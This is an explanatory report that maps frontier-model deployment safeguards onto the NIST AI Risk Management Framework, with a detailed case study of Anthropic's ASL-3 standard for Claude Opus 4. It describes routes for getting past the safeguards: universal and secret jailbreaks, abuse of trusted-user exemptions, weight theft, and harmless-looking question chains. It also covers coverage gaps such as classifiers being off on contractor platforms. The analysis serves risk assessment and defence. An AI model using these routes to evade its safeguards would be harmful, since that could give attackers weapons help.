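# Deployment safeguards for frontier AI models as risk mitigation under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

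## NIST's four responses to risk, and how a deployment safeguard counts as one

A deployment safeguard is a protection that a developer puts around an AI model in use to prevent, detect or stop misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI rely on such safeguards when they release a model that might help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI and wants to limit the resulting harm. It lists four ways to respond to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it.

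Mitigation means lowering the likelihood or magnitude of a harm while the activity behind it continues. A deployment safeguard often does this, but a developer can have one in place without making any harm much less likely or less severe. Even when a safeguard does mitigate a risk, someone still has to bear the risk that remains.

### The framework and its revision

NIST wrote the AI RMF under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a bank that checks its customers' faces and a company that releases a frontier model work from the same list of outcomes. NIST has since added a profile for generative AI and guidance on misuse, which are more relevant to the company releasing the model.

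The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies, assigns responsibility and decides how much risk it is willing to accept. Under Map, it works out who will use the system and in what setting, and identifies what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests for and tracks those risks, before deployment and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it decides what to do about them and assigns people and money to carry out the decision. Govern applies across the other three, and NIST says the actions are not a checklist and need not be done in order.

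NIST says on its main page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* that it is revising the document. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The deletions would affect GOVERN 3, which is about workforce diversity, but none of those subjects comes up in the outcomes of the Manage function, where the four responses are. The revision could go further than these deletions.

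The name may not last either. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), has the new title but still lists the framework under the old term. NIST (2026) used "SI" throughout its November announcement of a draft report on attacks and mitigations. Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some federal agencies still use "AI".

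### What NIST asks for under Manage

NIST divides each function into numbered outcomes. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists thirteen under Manage, and ten of them directly concern a model that is in use or about to be.

| Outcome | In plain words |
|---|---|
| MANAGE 1.1 | Decide whether the system does what it is for, and whether to go on developing or deploying it. |
| MANAGE 1.2 | Deal with the documented risks in order of impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. |
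| MANAGE 1.3 | Plan and write down a response to each high-priority risk. The options include mitigating, transferring, avoiding and accepting. |
| MANAGE 1.4 | Write down the negative risks left over for organisations that acquire the system and for end users. |
| MANAGE 2.2 | Have working means of sustaining the value of the system once it is deployed. |
| MANAGE 2.3 | When a previously unknown risk turns up, follow a procedure for responding and recovering. |
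| MANAGE 2.4 | Be able to override, disconnect or switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and know whose job that is. |
| MANAGE 4.1 | Monitor the system after deployment, with ways to take in feedback, hear appeals, respond to incidents and retire the system. |
| MANAGE 4.2 | Build measurable improvements into updates, and keep talking to interested parties. |
| MANAGE 4.3 | Tell the relevant parties, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and keep a record of the response. |

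The decision whether to proceed at all, in MANAGE 1.1, comes before the choice of response in 1.3. For a frontier model, the two are hard to separate, because a developer that would not release the model without safeguards relies on them both to justify proceeding under 1.1 and to treat the risk under 1.3. If the safeguards later turn out weaker than the developer thought, the release decision is in question too.

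NIST's introductory slides, *The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, divide the measures under Manage differently, into prevention and response. Modifying the system counts as prevention, while monitoring, incident plans and "kill switches" count as response. Deployment safeguards include measures of both kinds.

### Four responses, and a swimming pool

NIST lists four responses to risk in MANAGE 1.3: avoiding, mitigating, transferring and accepting it. It does not define them there, but they are ordinary terms in risk management. Suppose a family with a swimming pool worries that a neighbour's child might fall in. They could avoid the risk by filling the pool with earth. They could mitigate it with a fence, which makes an accident less likely, and with a lifebuoy and a first-aid course, which make an accident less likely to be fatal. They could transfer part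 of it by buying liability insurance. Or they could decide that the risk is small enough to accept and keep using the pool.

Insurance transfers the financial loss from an accident but does not prevent the accident. An insurer might require a safeguard such as a fence, but the fence would then be what reduces the danger. NIST mostly uses "transfer" to mean this kind of financial or contractual arrangement. *Manage*, the chapter on this function in NIST's companion Playbook of suggested actions, advises organisations to review their insurance policies, warranties and contracts for risk transfer procedures. An AI developer can transfer risk in the same way, for instance by making a customer contractually responsible for misuse. This determines who pays, but it makes misuse less likely only if the customer then acts to prevent it.

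Acceptance is easy to miss because it usually accompanies another response. A family that builds a fence, knowing that an agile ten-year-old could still climb it, has mitigated part of the risk and accepted the rest. Whoever deploys a model behind safeguards does the same, and calling that decision only "mitigation" leaves out that they have accepted a risk that falls mostly on others.

The distinction between mitigating and avoiding risk can also be unclear. If a company withholds a capability from the public but sells it to a few vetted customers, it has avoided most of the risk from the public and has to mitigate or accept the risk from the customers. Whether this counts as avoidance or mitigation depends on how one defines "the activity", and NIST gives no rule for that. The practical solution is to define the activity before classifying the response.

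### The safeguards and their nearest relatives in the Playbook

Frontier developers use five main kinds of deployment safeguard, usually in combination:

- Classifiers are models that label text; here they read users' prompts and the main model's answers, and block or flag the dangerous ones.
- Usage monitoring means looking across conversations and accounts for patterns of misuse that a single message might not give away.
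- An account ban cuts off a user whom the company has caught breaking its rules.
- Access tiers give the public a more restricted model and vetted users a less restricted one, an arrangement that goes by the name of trusted access.
- Rapid patching means closing a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, soon after somebody finds it.

None of these appears in the AI RMF by name, but the Playbook suggests similar controls under MANAGE 2.2, including authentication, throttling and "business rules" that limit or restrict a system's outputs in certain contexts. Authentication means checking who the user is. Without it, access tiers can't be enforced and a banned user can come back. Throttling caps how fast or how often somebody can send requests, which slows down an attacker who wants to try ten thousand wordings until one gets through. An output classifier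 enforces roughly the same kind of rule as a business rule that limits outputs, but it has to classify text by meaning, while a simple business rule might only match a category or a keyword.

Deployment safeguards fit the purpose of MANAGE 2.2 less well than they fit its controls. MANAGE 2.2 is about sustaining the value of a deployed system, and NIST's explanation of it mostly concerns drift, the way a system's performance shifts over time. Its examples of safety considerations are capping the speed of autonomous vehicles and restricting the illicit content that a system recommends to minors. The explanation does not address adversaries who try to get around the controls. NIST addresses them under MANAGE 2.3, where it acknowledges that people can attack or misuse AI systems in ways their makers did not foresee, and recommends continual monitoring, response plans and a way to deactivate the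 system. Patching a newly found jailbreak belongs under that outcome. The Playbook therefore covers a developer's barriers to misuse under MANAGE 2.2 and the response to people who get past them under MANAGE 2.3.

More helpfully, NIST mentions in the Measure chapter of the Core, without elaborating, that an organisation can use "compensating, detective, deterrent, directive, and recovery controls". Usage monitoring is a detective control, and the threat of a ban is a deterrent one. A classifier that blocks an answer is preventive, so it fits none of the five especially well, though one could call it compensating if the underlying model would otherwise have answered.

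### Likelihood, magnitude and an invented example

Mitigation in this sense depends on what risk is. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of the framework, the agency defines it as a composite of the probability of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not commit itself to a formula. The simplest one is multiplication:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

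Suppose that fraudsters make 100 attempts a year to run scam campaigns with a chatbot (all figures here are invented). With no safeguards, 40 per cent of the attempts turn into a working campaign, and each campaign cheats 500 people. The developer then adds a classifier that refuses most of the requests a fraudster needs to get started, and the success rate drops to 10 per cent. Next it adds usage monitoring and account bans, which cut campaigns off after 100 victims on average but don't stop any from starting.

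| Invented figures | Attempts | Chance of success | Victims per campaign | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 40% | 500 | 20,000 |
| With a classifier | 100 | 10% | 500 | 5,000 |
| With a classifier, monitoring and bans | 100 | 10% | 100 | 1,000 |

The classifier lowered the likelihood of harm and the monitoring lowered its magnitude, so both count as mitigation in NIST's sense. The residual risk is that a thousand people still lose their money.

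Real cases depart from this calculation in several ways. One is that safeguards can fail all at once. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a domain, and every fraudster uses it, the success rate returns to 40 per cent and the expected number of victims rises to 4,000, even though the monitoring works as before. An average catch rate measured before the jailbreak came out would not predict this increase. Fast patching matters because extra victims accumulate until the jailbreak is fixed.

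Attackers can also go elsewhere. The classifier stopped 30 campaigns. If 15 of them move to another company's unprotected model and cheat 500 people each, those 7,500 victims are missing from the first developer's figures. The developer has mitigated the risk from its own product by 95 per cent, while the total number of victims has fallen from 20,000 to 8,500. Both figures are correct, so a claim that a safeguard "reduces risk" is incomplete unless it is clear whether that means risk from the developer's product or risk to the public.

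The largest departure concerns rare and enormous harms, above all from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Stopping a fraud after 100 victims is a real gain, but a single successful biological attack may be the whole catastrophe. Monitoring therefore helps mainly if it catches the person before the attack, which lowers the likelihood of harm. Judging the safeguard then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate from past events, because there are too few of them. NIST writes that the inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is either high or low, and that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. A developer can count how many attack prompts a classifier catches in a test, but concluding that an attack has become less likely requires further assumptions about who the attackers are, how hard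 they will try, and what else they need besides the model's help.

Test results are still often the best evidence available, and a safeguard that fails its tests badly is unlikely to do better against real attackers. But for the worst harms, a claim of mitigation is an argument that relies only partly on measurements, so it can be wrong even if every measurement is correct.

### Three wordings of residual risk

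NIST describes residual risk in three ways that are not equivalent. Section 1 of the framework, *Framing Risk*, defines it as the "risk remaining after risk treatment", which NIST takes from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". In the Playbook's notes on MANAGE 1.4, it consists of risks that the organisation has accepted or transferred, and the suggested action also includes risks that have received only minimal mitigation.

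These wordings give different results in the invented fraud case. On the first, the residual risk is the thousand victims. On the second, read literally, it might be nothing, since the developer has mitigated the fraud risk and it is therefore no longer "unmitigated". NIST probably means the unmitigated part of each risk, which would include the thousand victims, but that isn't stated in the text. It is also unclear how to combine fraud victims and a small chance of a pandemic in one sum. On the Playbook wording, a 95 per cent reduction is more than minimal mitigation, so the thousand victims belong in the document only if the developer acknowledges having accepted them.

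Two developers with the same safeguards and the same victims could therefore record quite different residual risks, and each could cite NIST's text in support. The first of the three wordings is the best because it counts all the risk that remains, whatever the developer did or failed to do, and a developer cannot reduce that total by relabelling risks.

There is also a gap in who is told about residual risks. MANAGE 1.4 covers residual risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users", meaning the businesses that buy or build on the model and the people who type into it. In section 1, NIST writes that residual risk also directly affects individuals and communities, and elsewhere in the chapter that the people who may be harmed are not always users of the system. Yet when NIST explains in section 1 why documenting the risk is useful, it mentions making the provider think the risks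 through and informing end users, but not informing others who may be harmed. MANAGE 4.3 does include affected communities, but for incidents and errors, so on the plain wording they are told about a risk only after it has led to one.

NIST's advice on disclosing residual risk seems to assume a reader who wants to stay safe. That assumption works for most AI products, because the user and the potential victim are often the same person. In cases of misuse, the user may be the attacker, and the people at risk may never have heard of the model. An exact account of what a classifier still lets through would help the public, regulators and other developers, but it would also help the attacker. NIST offers little guidance on how much of the residual risk to publish when some readers want to exploit it.

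### No set tolerance, and one reason to stop

The AI RMF does not prescribe how much residual risk is acceptable. It leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, which NIST defines as the organisation's readiness "to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". Laws, regulations and industry norms can influence the level, and where no established guidelines exist, organisations "should define reasonable risk tolerance". MEASURE 2.6 allows deployment only if the residual negative risk does not exceed this tolerance. An organisation could meet this condition by lowering the risk or by having set a high tolerance.

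NIST has good reasons not to set risk tolerances itself. The same framework has to serve hospitals and video game makers, and no single number would suit both. NIST also says that negative risk cannot be eliminated entirely and that trying to do so can waste scarce resources. But letting an organisation set its own tolerance works best when it also suffers the losses. When the losses fall on others, "readiness to bear the risk" is an odd description of what the organisation is doing. NIST partly acknowledges this difficulty, writing that as long as the problem of specifying tolerances remains unresolved, there may be contexts where a risk management framework is "not yet readily ...". Frontier developers have meanwhile written their own thresholds. Examples include Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of requirements for protecting models that may help novices make weapons of mass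 destruction, and OpenAI's High capability level, at which a model needs safeguards before deployment.

However, NIST writes in section 1 that if an AI system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

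Read strictly, this clause means that work should stop on any model that could help somebody cause mass casualties, because such a model presents a catastrophic risk. A developer will answer that work can continue because its safeguards manage the risk sufficiently. The wording allows either reading, since NIST gives no test for "sufficiently". If the test is the developer's own risk tolerance, the clause adds little to MEASURE 2.6. But NIST lists kinds of situation here and doesn't refer to anybody's tolerance, so it probably means that some risks are unacceptable however much risk an organisation is willing to accept. On either reading, the safeguards have to be good enough to justify continuing, which takes more than reducing the risk somewhat. The clause also covers both development and deployment, and a classifier around a public product does nothing about a model that the company keeps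 for internal use.

The Playbook has more concrete triggers. Under MANAGE 2.4, NIST says an organisation may need to switch off all or part of a system, for example when risks exceed the tolerance threshold, when mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity, or when nobody can find or apply a feasible mitigation for an impending risk in time. The last case resembles that of a developer that learns of a serious jailbreak and has no patch ready. The framework is voluntary, so NIST does not require the developer to act on this trigger.

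### Five questions to ask of each case

NIST's outcomes can be boiled down to a handful of questions for any particular safeguard.

1. Which risk is the developer treating, and whose tolerance decides how much is too much? "Misuse" is too broad to be an answer. Fraud and biological weapons call for different safeguards and different evidence.
2. Which of the four responses is it? Where the answer is a mixture, as it usually will be, each part needs naming, including the risk that the developer has accepted.
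3. What evidence shows that the likelihood or the magnitude of the harm fell? A description of the safeguard doesn't count. A test result counts for something, and for more if outsiders ran the test and the attackers in it had time, skill and a reason to try.
4. What risk remains, and who is told about it? Customers and users are the people NIST names in MANAGE 1.4, but those who would suffer from misuse are often neither.
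5. What would reopen the decision? It could be a new jailbreak, a more capable model or an actual incident. A developer that has named its triggers in advance, and given somebody the authority to act on them, is in a much better position to restrict or withdraw a model than one that has to start the argument from scratch with the product already on sale.

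## Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with protections it was not sure the model needed. The company assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), and Opus 4 was the first to run under ASL-3. All its earlier models had run under the ASL-2 baseline, which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 consists of a Security Standard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a Deployment Standard against misuse by people with access to the model.

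Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the company keep a model at ASL-2 only if it could show that the model was well below certain thresholds of dangerous capability. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed them. Anthropic had shown this for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tests for CBRN weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections before it had determined whether Opus 4 required them,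 partly because it wanted them ready before a model definitely did and partly because it expected to need practice in running them.

Anthropic never firmly established whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes the results of a trial in which novices had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 was 2.8 times. The stated error was 13 percentage points either way, so the true ratio could be above or below the threshold. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic wrote in the same report that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors.

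The AI RMF leaves such cases open, so by treating the risk as high until shown otherwise Anthropic went further than NIST asks.

### The threshold and the target

The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, which Anthropic's policy defines as the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to "create/obtain and deploy" CBRN weapons. Both of Anthropic's May 2025 reports on ASL-3 quote the threshold as help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. The second wording is broader because a model that helped with only one of those stages would meet it.

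Anthropic was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. In the simple risk formula, the harm per attack stays about the same, but more people attempt attacks and more of them succeed. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers help to state weapons programmes.

Once a model reaches CBRN-3, or Anthropic can't rule out that it has, the Deployment Standard requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". If Anthropic cannot meet the standard, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, which in NIST's terms would be avoiding the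 risk.

### The seven criteria

Anthropic must satisfy seven criteria to show that it is robust in this sense. It set out its case in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of an internal document.

The threat modelling criterion requires Anthropic to make a "compelling case" that it has sufficiently mapped the ways someone could catastrophically misuse the system, and to commit to revising that map. Anthropic consulted specialists from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others, and drew on a workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Outsiders can read Anthropic's conclusions, but the detailed threat models behind them are internal.

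Defence in depth requires a series of layers, each able to catch an attempt that got past the last. The innermost layer is the model's own training to refuse. Around it Anthropic placed its Constitutional Classifiers, which work in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" describing prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, generated synthetic prompts and answers of each kind, and trained the classifiers on these. It also counts three other measures as layers:

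- Offline monitoring uses slower and more powerful classifiers to go over conversations afterwards.
- A bug bounty pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks, at first up to $26,000 each.
- Threat intelligence contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

These three measures help Anthropic find vulnerabilities, but they don't stop an attacker from getting an answer through one that nobody has reported yet. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" one of them, offline monitoring, because the company hadn't found it actionable enough to prioritise.

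Red-teaming must show that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophe, compared with other available tools. The policy sets no number of hours or pass mark, on the grounds that these depend on the quality of monitoring and patching. Anthropic relied on exercises with outside testers, automated tests before release, and a bug bounty on classifiers it had not yet deployed. It launched the bounty to help it meet the standard, as it explained in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The largest exercises used earlier and bigger classifiers than those protecting Opus 4, so their results apply only partly to that model's safeguards.

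Rapid remediation means finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly enough that the system as a whole does not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe. Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, but that deeper flaws would take weeks or months to fix.

Monitoring is probably the criterion that Anthropic met least well. It requires the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system is "operating within the accepted risk range". Anthropic listed what it would watch, including changes in the threat model, leaked credentials, the black-market value of jailbreaks and differences in protection between its products. It promised that its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would investigate any change that could materially weaken its argument and take corrective action within 30 days.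 But it didn't state a threshold for any of these measures. It wrote that it might strengthen its defences if it believed there were "excessive public exploits", without saying how many would be excessive, and it described its possible responses as illustrations rather than commitments.

The criterion on trusted users allows Anthropic to give some customers a model with fewer safeguards if other controls provide equivalent assurance. Anthropic vets these customers by hand, checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. It can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions. Anthropic was also willing to serve the model without classifiers on isolated government networks to any number of authorised users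 with US Secret or Top Secret clearance.

The last criterion covers third-party environments, such as the cloud platforms through which other companies sell access to Claude. Anthropic has to document how a model meets the other six criteria in those environments. It kept that documentation internal for confidentiality reasons, but said that the classifiers and access controls were the same everywhere and that offline monitoring and patching differed in some technical details.

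Each criterion has a rough counterpart in the AI RMF. The NIST column below is an interpretation, since Anthropic organised its evidence by its own criteria.

| ASL-3 criterion | Main measure for Opus 4 | Nearest NIST outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Consultations with biosecurity specialists | MEASURE 3.1: identify and track existing and emergent risks |
| Defence in depth | Refusal training and real-time classifiers | MANAGE 1.3: plan a response to high-priority risks |
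| Red-teaming | Outside testers, automated tests, bug bounty | MEASURE 2.7: evaluate security and resilience |
| Rapid remediation | Retraining classifiers on newly found jailbreaks | MANAGE 2.3: respond to previously unknown risks |
| Monitoring | Offline monitoring, threat intelligence, yearly review | MANAGE 4.1: monitor the system after deployment |
| Trusted users | Manual vetting and revocable exemptions | MANAGE 2.2: controls that sustain the deployed system's value |
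| Third-party environments | The same classifiers and access controls on every platform | MANAGE 3.1: monitor and control third-party risks |

The last match is the loosest, because NIST mostly addresses risks from third-party software or data, whereas Anthropic's criterion covers its own model running on third-party computers. Two of NIST's outcomes have no counterpart, since none of the seven criteria requires Anthropic to document residual risk (MANAGE 1.4) or to tell affected communities about incidents (MANAGE 4.3).

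### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

Anthropic's argument that these measures are sufficient depends on the assumption that a novice could not make a weapon with help from a single answer. The specialists it consulted said the processes demand knowledge and skill, are prone to failure, and often have one or more bottlenecks. Anthropic concluded that a novice would need "substantial and persistent guidance", meaning dozens of queries over weeks if not months.

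Many jailbreaks make a model's answers vaguer or less accurate, so a novice who needs dozens of good answers needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact. Anthropic calls this a "highly effective universal jailbreak". For most models at the time, such jailbreaks were public and easy to use, so refusal training alone was a weak barrier. Anthropic argued that its classifiers made them much harder to find, and that most of the universal jailbreaks its testers did find badly degraded the answers. In one small trial, novices with a jailbroken model planned no better than novices with only the internet. Anthropic also expected to learn of new jailbreaks through the bounty and the contractors, and to patch them before a project of several months could finish.

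The argument is reasonable, and most of its steps have some evidence behind them. The weakest step is the assumption about long projects, because everything else depends on it and the evidence for it is expert opinion that Anthropic has not published. If a novice could get what they needed in an afternoon, brief jailbreaks would matter much more and fast patching would help much less.

Anthropic interpreted "robust" qualitatively, as requiring it to identify the most salient and likely paths to harm and put "significant obstacles" in them. It wrote that it could not quantify the risk in a way "grounded in solid real-world statistics", because nobody has established empirically how far AI helps people make such weapons. It measured harm against a baseline in which attackers had only the tools of 2023. This baseline is fairly strict, since a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing to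 a competitor's equally dangerous one.

NIST allows qualitative measures of performance under MEASURE 2.3, and under MEASURE 1.1 it asks organisations to document the risks they cannot measure, which Anthropic did. However, "significant obstacles" is a weaker phrase than "robust", because robustness also depends on how many attackers there are and how determined they are. Obstacles count as mitigation in NIST's sense if they lower the likelihood of an attack, but they do not show that the likelihood is low enough.

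Anthropic justified its reading by explaining that almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak when it wrote the standard, and that it had committed to changing that. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly.

### Seven routes to a working model

To test whether the obstacles were enough, Anthropic went through seven variants of the threat:

1. The attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anybody can find with an internet search.
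2. The attacker discovers such a jailbreak and keeps it secret.
3. The attacker gets a secret jailbreak from somebody else, perhaps on the black market.
4. The attacker exploits an exemption for trusted users, either by winning approval or by stealing an approved customer's access key.
5. The attacker steals the model's weights and runs the model without classifiers.
6. Somebody else steals the weights and makes an unprotected copy widely available.
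7. The attacker gets substantial help without any of these, for instance by asking seemingly harmless questions.

Anthropic treated the public jailbreak as the most likely route and called the other six unlikely. It considered secret jailbreaks unlikely because an attacker would have to find or buy one well before anyone else reported it. The bounty encourages such reports. Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who took 50 hours to find a jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, so most people who found one would have good reason to report it. The exception is someone who wants to build the weapon, and offline monitoring was the measure best placed to catch them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic called it "plausible" that an attacker would find a secret jailbreak, though it still thought this less likely than an attacker using a public one.

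Anthropic's argument that the weights are protected from theft relies on the Security Standard, whose scope excludes attackers such as sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. In the public version, Anthropic says only that the classifiers are designed to block attempts that use harmless-looking questions, and gives no evidence that they succeed. Anthropic redacted the eighth variant on the February list in full.

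None of the seven described a gap that already existed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers for training. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an article about a later risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them without adequate screening, and Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have been hired.

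The contractors somewhat resembled the trusted users of the fourth variant, except that Anthropic had never decided to trust them. It had promised in May 2025 to keep testing whether protections were consistent across its products, but it had not considered that the risk could arise on these platforms. The Deployment Standard covers use by Anthropic's own employees as well as its customers, so the platforms were probably within its scope. When Anthropic searched the old conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk. It nevertheless corrected its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in February 2026, and wrote that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought. The gap is strong evidence that Anthropic had not sufficiently mapped the threats, but only weak evidence that anybody was harmed.

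### One day in five to ten

Anthropic did give a figure for public jailbreaks, the route it worried about most. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", which is at most 37 to 73 days a year. If each jailbreak worked for ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's range for quick patches, that limit would allow four to seven public jailbreaks a year.

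Suppose that an attacker's project takes 60 days. At the ceiling, a public jailbreak would work on 6 to 12 of those days on average, but how much this helps the attacker depends on how the days fall. If each day were an independent draw, the chance of getting no usable day at all would be 0.9 to the power of 60, or about 0.2 per cent, at one day in ten, and far less at one day in five. In reality a jailbreak stays open until somebody closes it, so usable days come in runs. If every run lasted ten days and began at random, about 48 per cent of 60-day projects would meet no working jailbreak at one day in ten, and about 21 per cent at one day in five. (The first figure is 0.9 to the power of 7. A project escapes only if no run begins during its 60 days or the ten days before, and those 70 days are seven times the length of a run.)

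Either way, many attackers would get some help. Somebody with 60 questions and 12 usable days would need to ask only five a day, and could save up questions in between. Interruptions would still hinder a novice, who can't foresee which step will fail, and a new jailbreak may take time to learn and may give worse answers. But at the ceiling of the estimate, the safeguards would be more likely to delay a patient attacker than to stop one. The argument is much stronger if the true figure is well below the ceiling.

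As of February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not become aware of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its contractors had found none in private forums either, though it admitted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. Public jailbreaks had been rarer than the estimate allowed. However, jailbreaks reported through the bounty or by outside testers had taken longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped, so a public one might also have stayed open longer than the company originally expected.

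### What Anthropic left outside

Anthropic "provisionally excluded" from its main analysis any threat that does not involve weeks or months of interaction with the model. It conceded that a novice might get a detailed plan in one short session and then carry it out over months without further help, and that it had no confident view of how likely this was. However, it thought sustained advice would be far more useful to someone with months to spend. Its classifiers also block short requests, so the exclusion reduces assurance against these threats but does not eliminate it.

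A second exclusion concerned approaches to CBRN weapons that Anthropic had not concentrated on. The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic says in a footnote that the classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons" and that it was considering extending them to some of the others. In the launch announcement, however, Anthropic described classifiers trained on "CBRN-related prompts" that block "a narrow class of harmful CBRN information", so anyone who read only the announcement would probably have thought that they covered all four kinds of weapon. For chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, Opus 4 relied mainly on its training to refuse, which Anthropic considered easy to get past on most models.

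In February 2026 Anthropic argued that lack of materials is a bigger obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons than lack of knowledge, and that chemical attacks would probably have to be repeated many times to become catastrophic, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. If so, AI help adds most to the biological risk, and it makes sense for a company with limited resources to start there. But this doesn't show that the chemical, radiological and nuclear risks are negligible.

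Anthropic also said in the announcement that the measures did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. Extracting such facts matters little, since anybody can look them up, but a narrow jailbreak matters more if an attacker needs help with only one hard step of a project.

### Who accepted the remaining risk

These exclusions amount to accepted risk in NIST's sense, although Anthropic did not use the term for them. Anthropic knew of the threats, judged them less likely than the ones it concentrated on, and released the model without strong assurance against them. The risk from short interactions was partly mitigated and partly accepted. The risk from chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons received something closer to what the Playbook calls "minimal mitigation".

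Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" that the safeguards meet the standard. Before going ahead, they share that determination with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. The officer also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. This fits NIST's GOVERN 2.3, under which executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about AI risk, and it is better than leaving the decision to the team that wants to release the product. But the people who would suffer from a biological attack had no part in the decision on Claude Opus 4, and nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

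Anthropic wrote that the required safeguards were "intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels", but the policy did not define those levels independently of the safeguards. In practice, the risk counted as acceptable if the safeguards met the standard, and Anthropic decided what the standard required. The AI RMF allows this, but outsiders can learn fairly little from Anthropic's compliance with its own standard about whether the residual risk was acceptable to anybody else.

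Redaction makes Anthropic's reasoning harder for outsiders to assess. MANAGE 1.4 calls for residual risk to be documented but does not require the documentation to be public, so a full internal record could satisfy it. Anthropic had good reason to withhold its ranking of weapon routes from attackers, and it went beyond the wording of MANAGE 1.4 by disclosing that protection was lower against short interactions and other weapon routes. But the case for tolerating those gaps depends on the excluded routes being less likely, and the evidence for that is in threat models that outsiders cannot see. They can check whether Anthropic's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they have to take the most important assumption on trust. One remedy would be for an independent reviewer with access to the unredacted version to publish a judgement without the details.

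### Proportionate rather than perfect

Anthropic argued that its policy does not require a standard of robustness to cover every path to harm, or to stop every attempt on the paths it does cover, though the company anticipated the objection that the standard should. The policy's criteria on patching and monitoring would make no sense if Anthropic had expected every attack to fail. The policy also calls for a "proportional" and "iterative" approach, and Anthropic argued that extraordinarily restrictive measures could impose burdens that outweighed their benefits and draw effort away from other work on reducing risk.

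This reply succeeds against the demand for perfection. NIST likewise warns against trying to eliminate risk entirely, and a rule against any residual risk would forbid nearly every useful technology. A classifier that blocks more of the dangerous questions about biology will also block more of the harmless ones that students and researchers ask.

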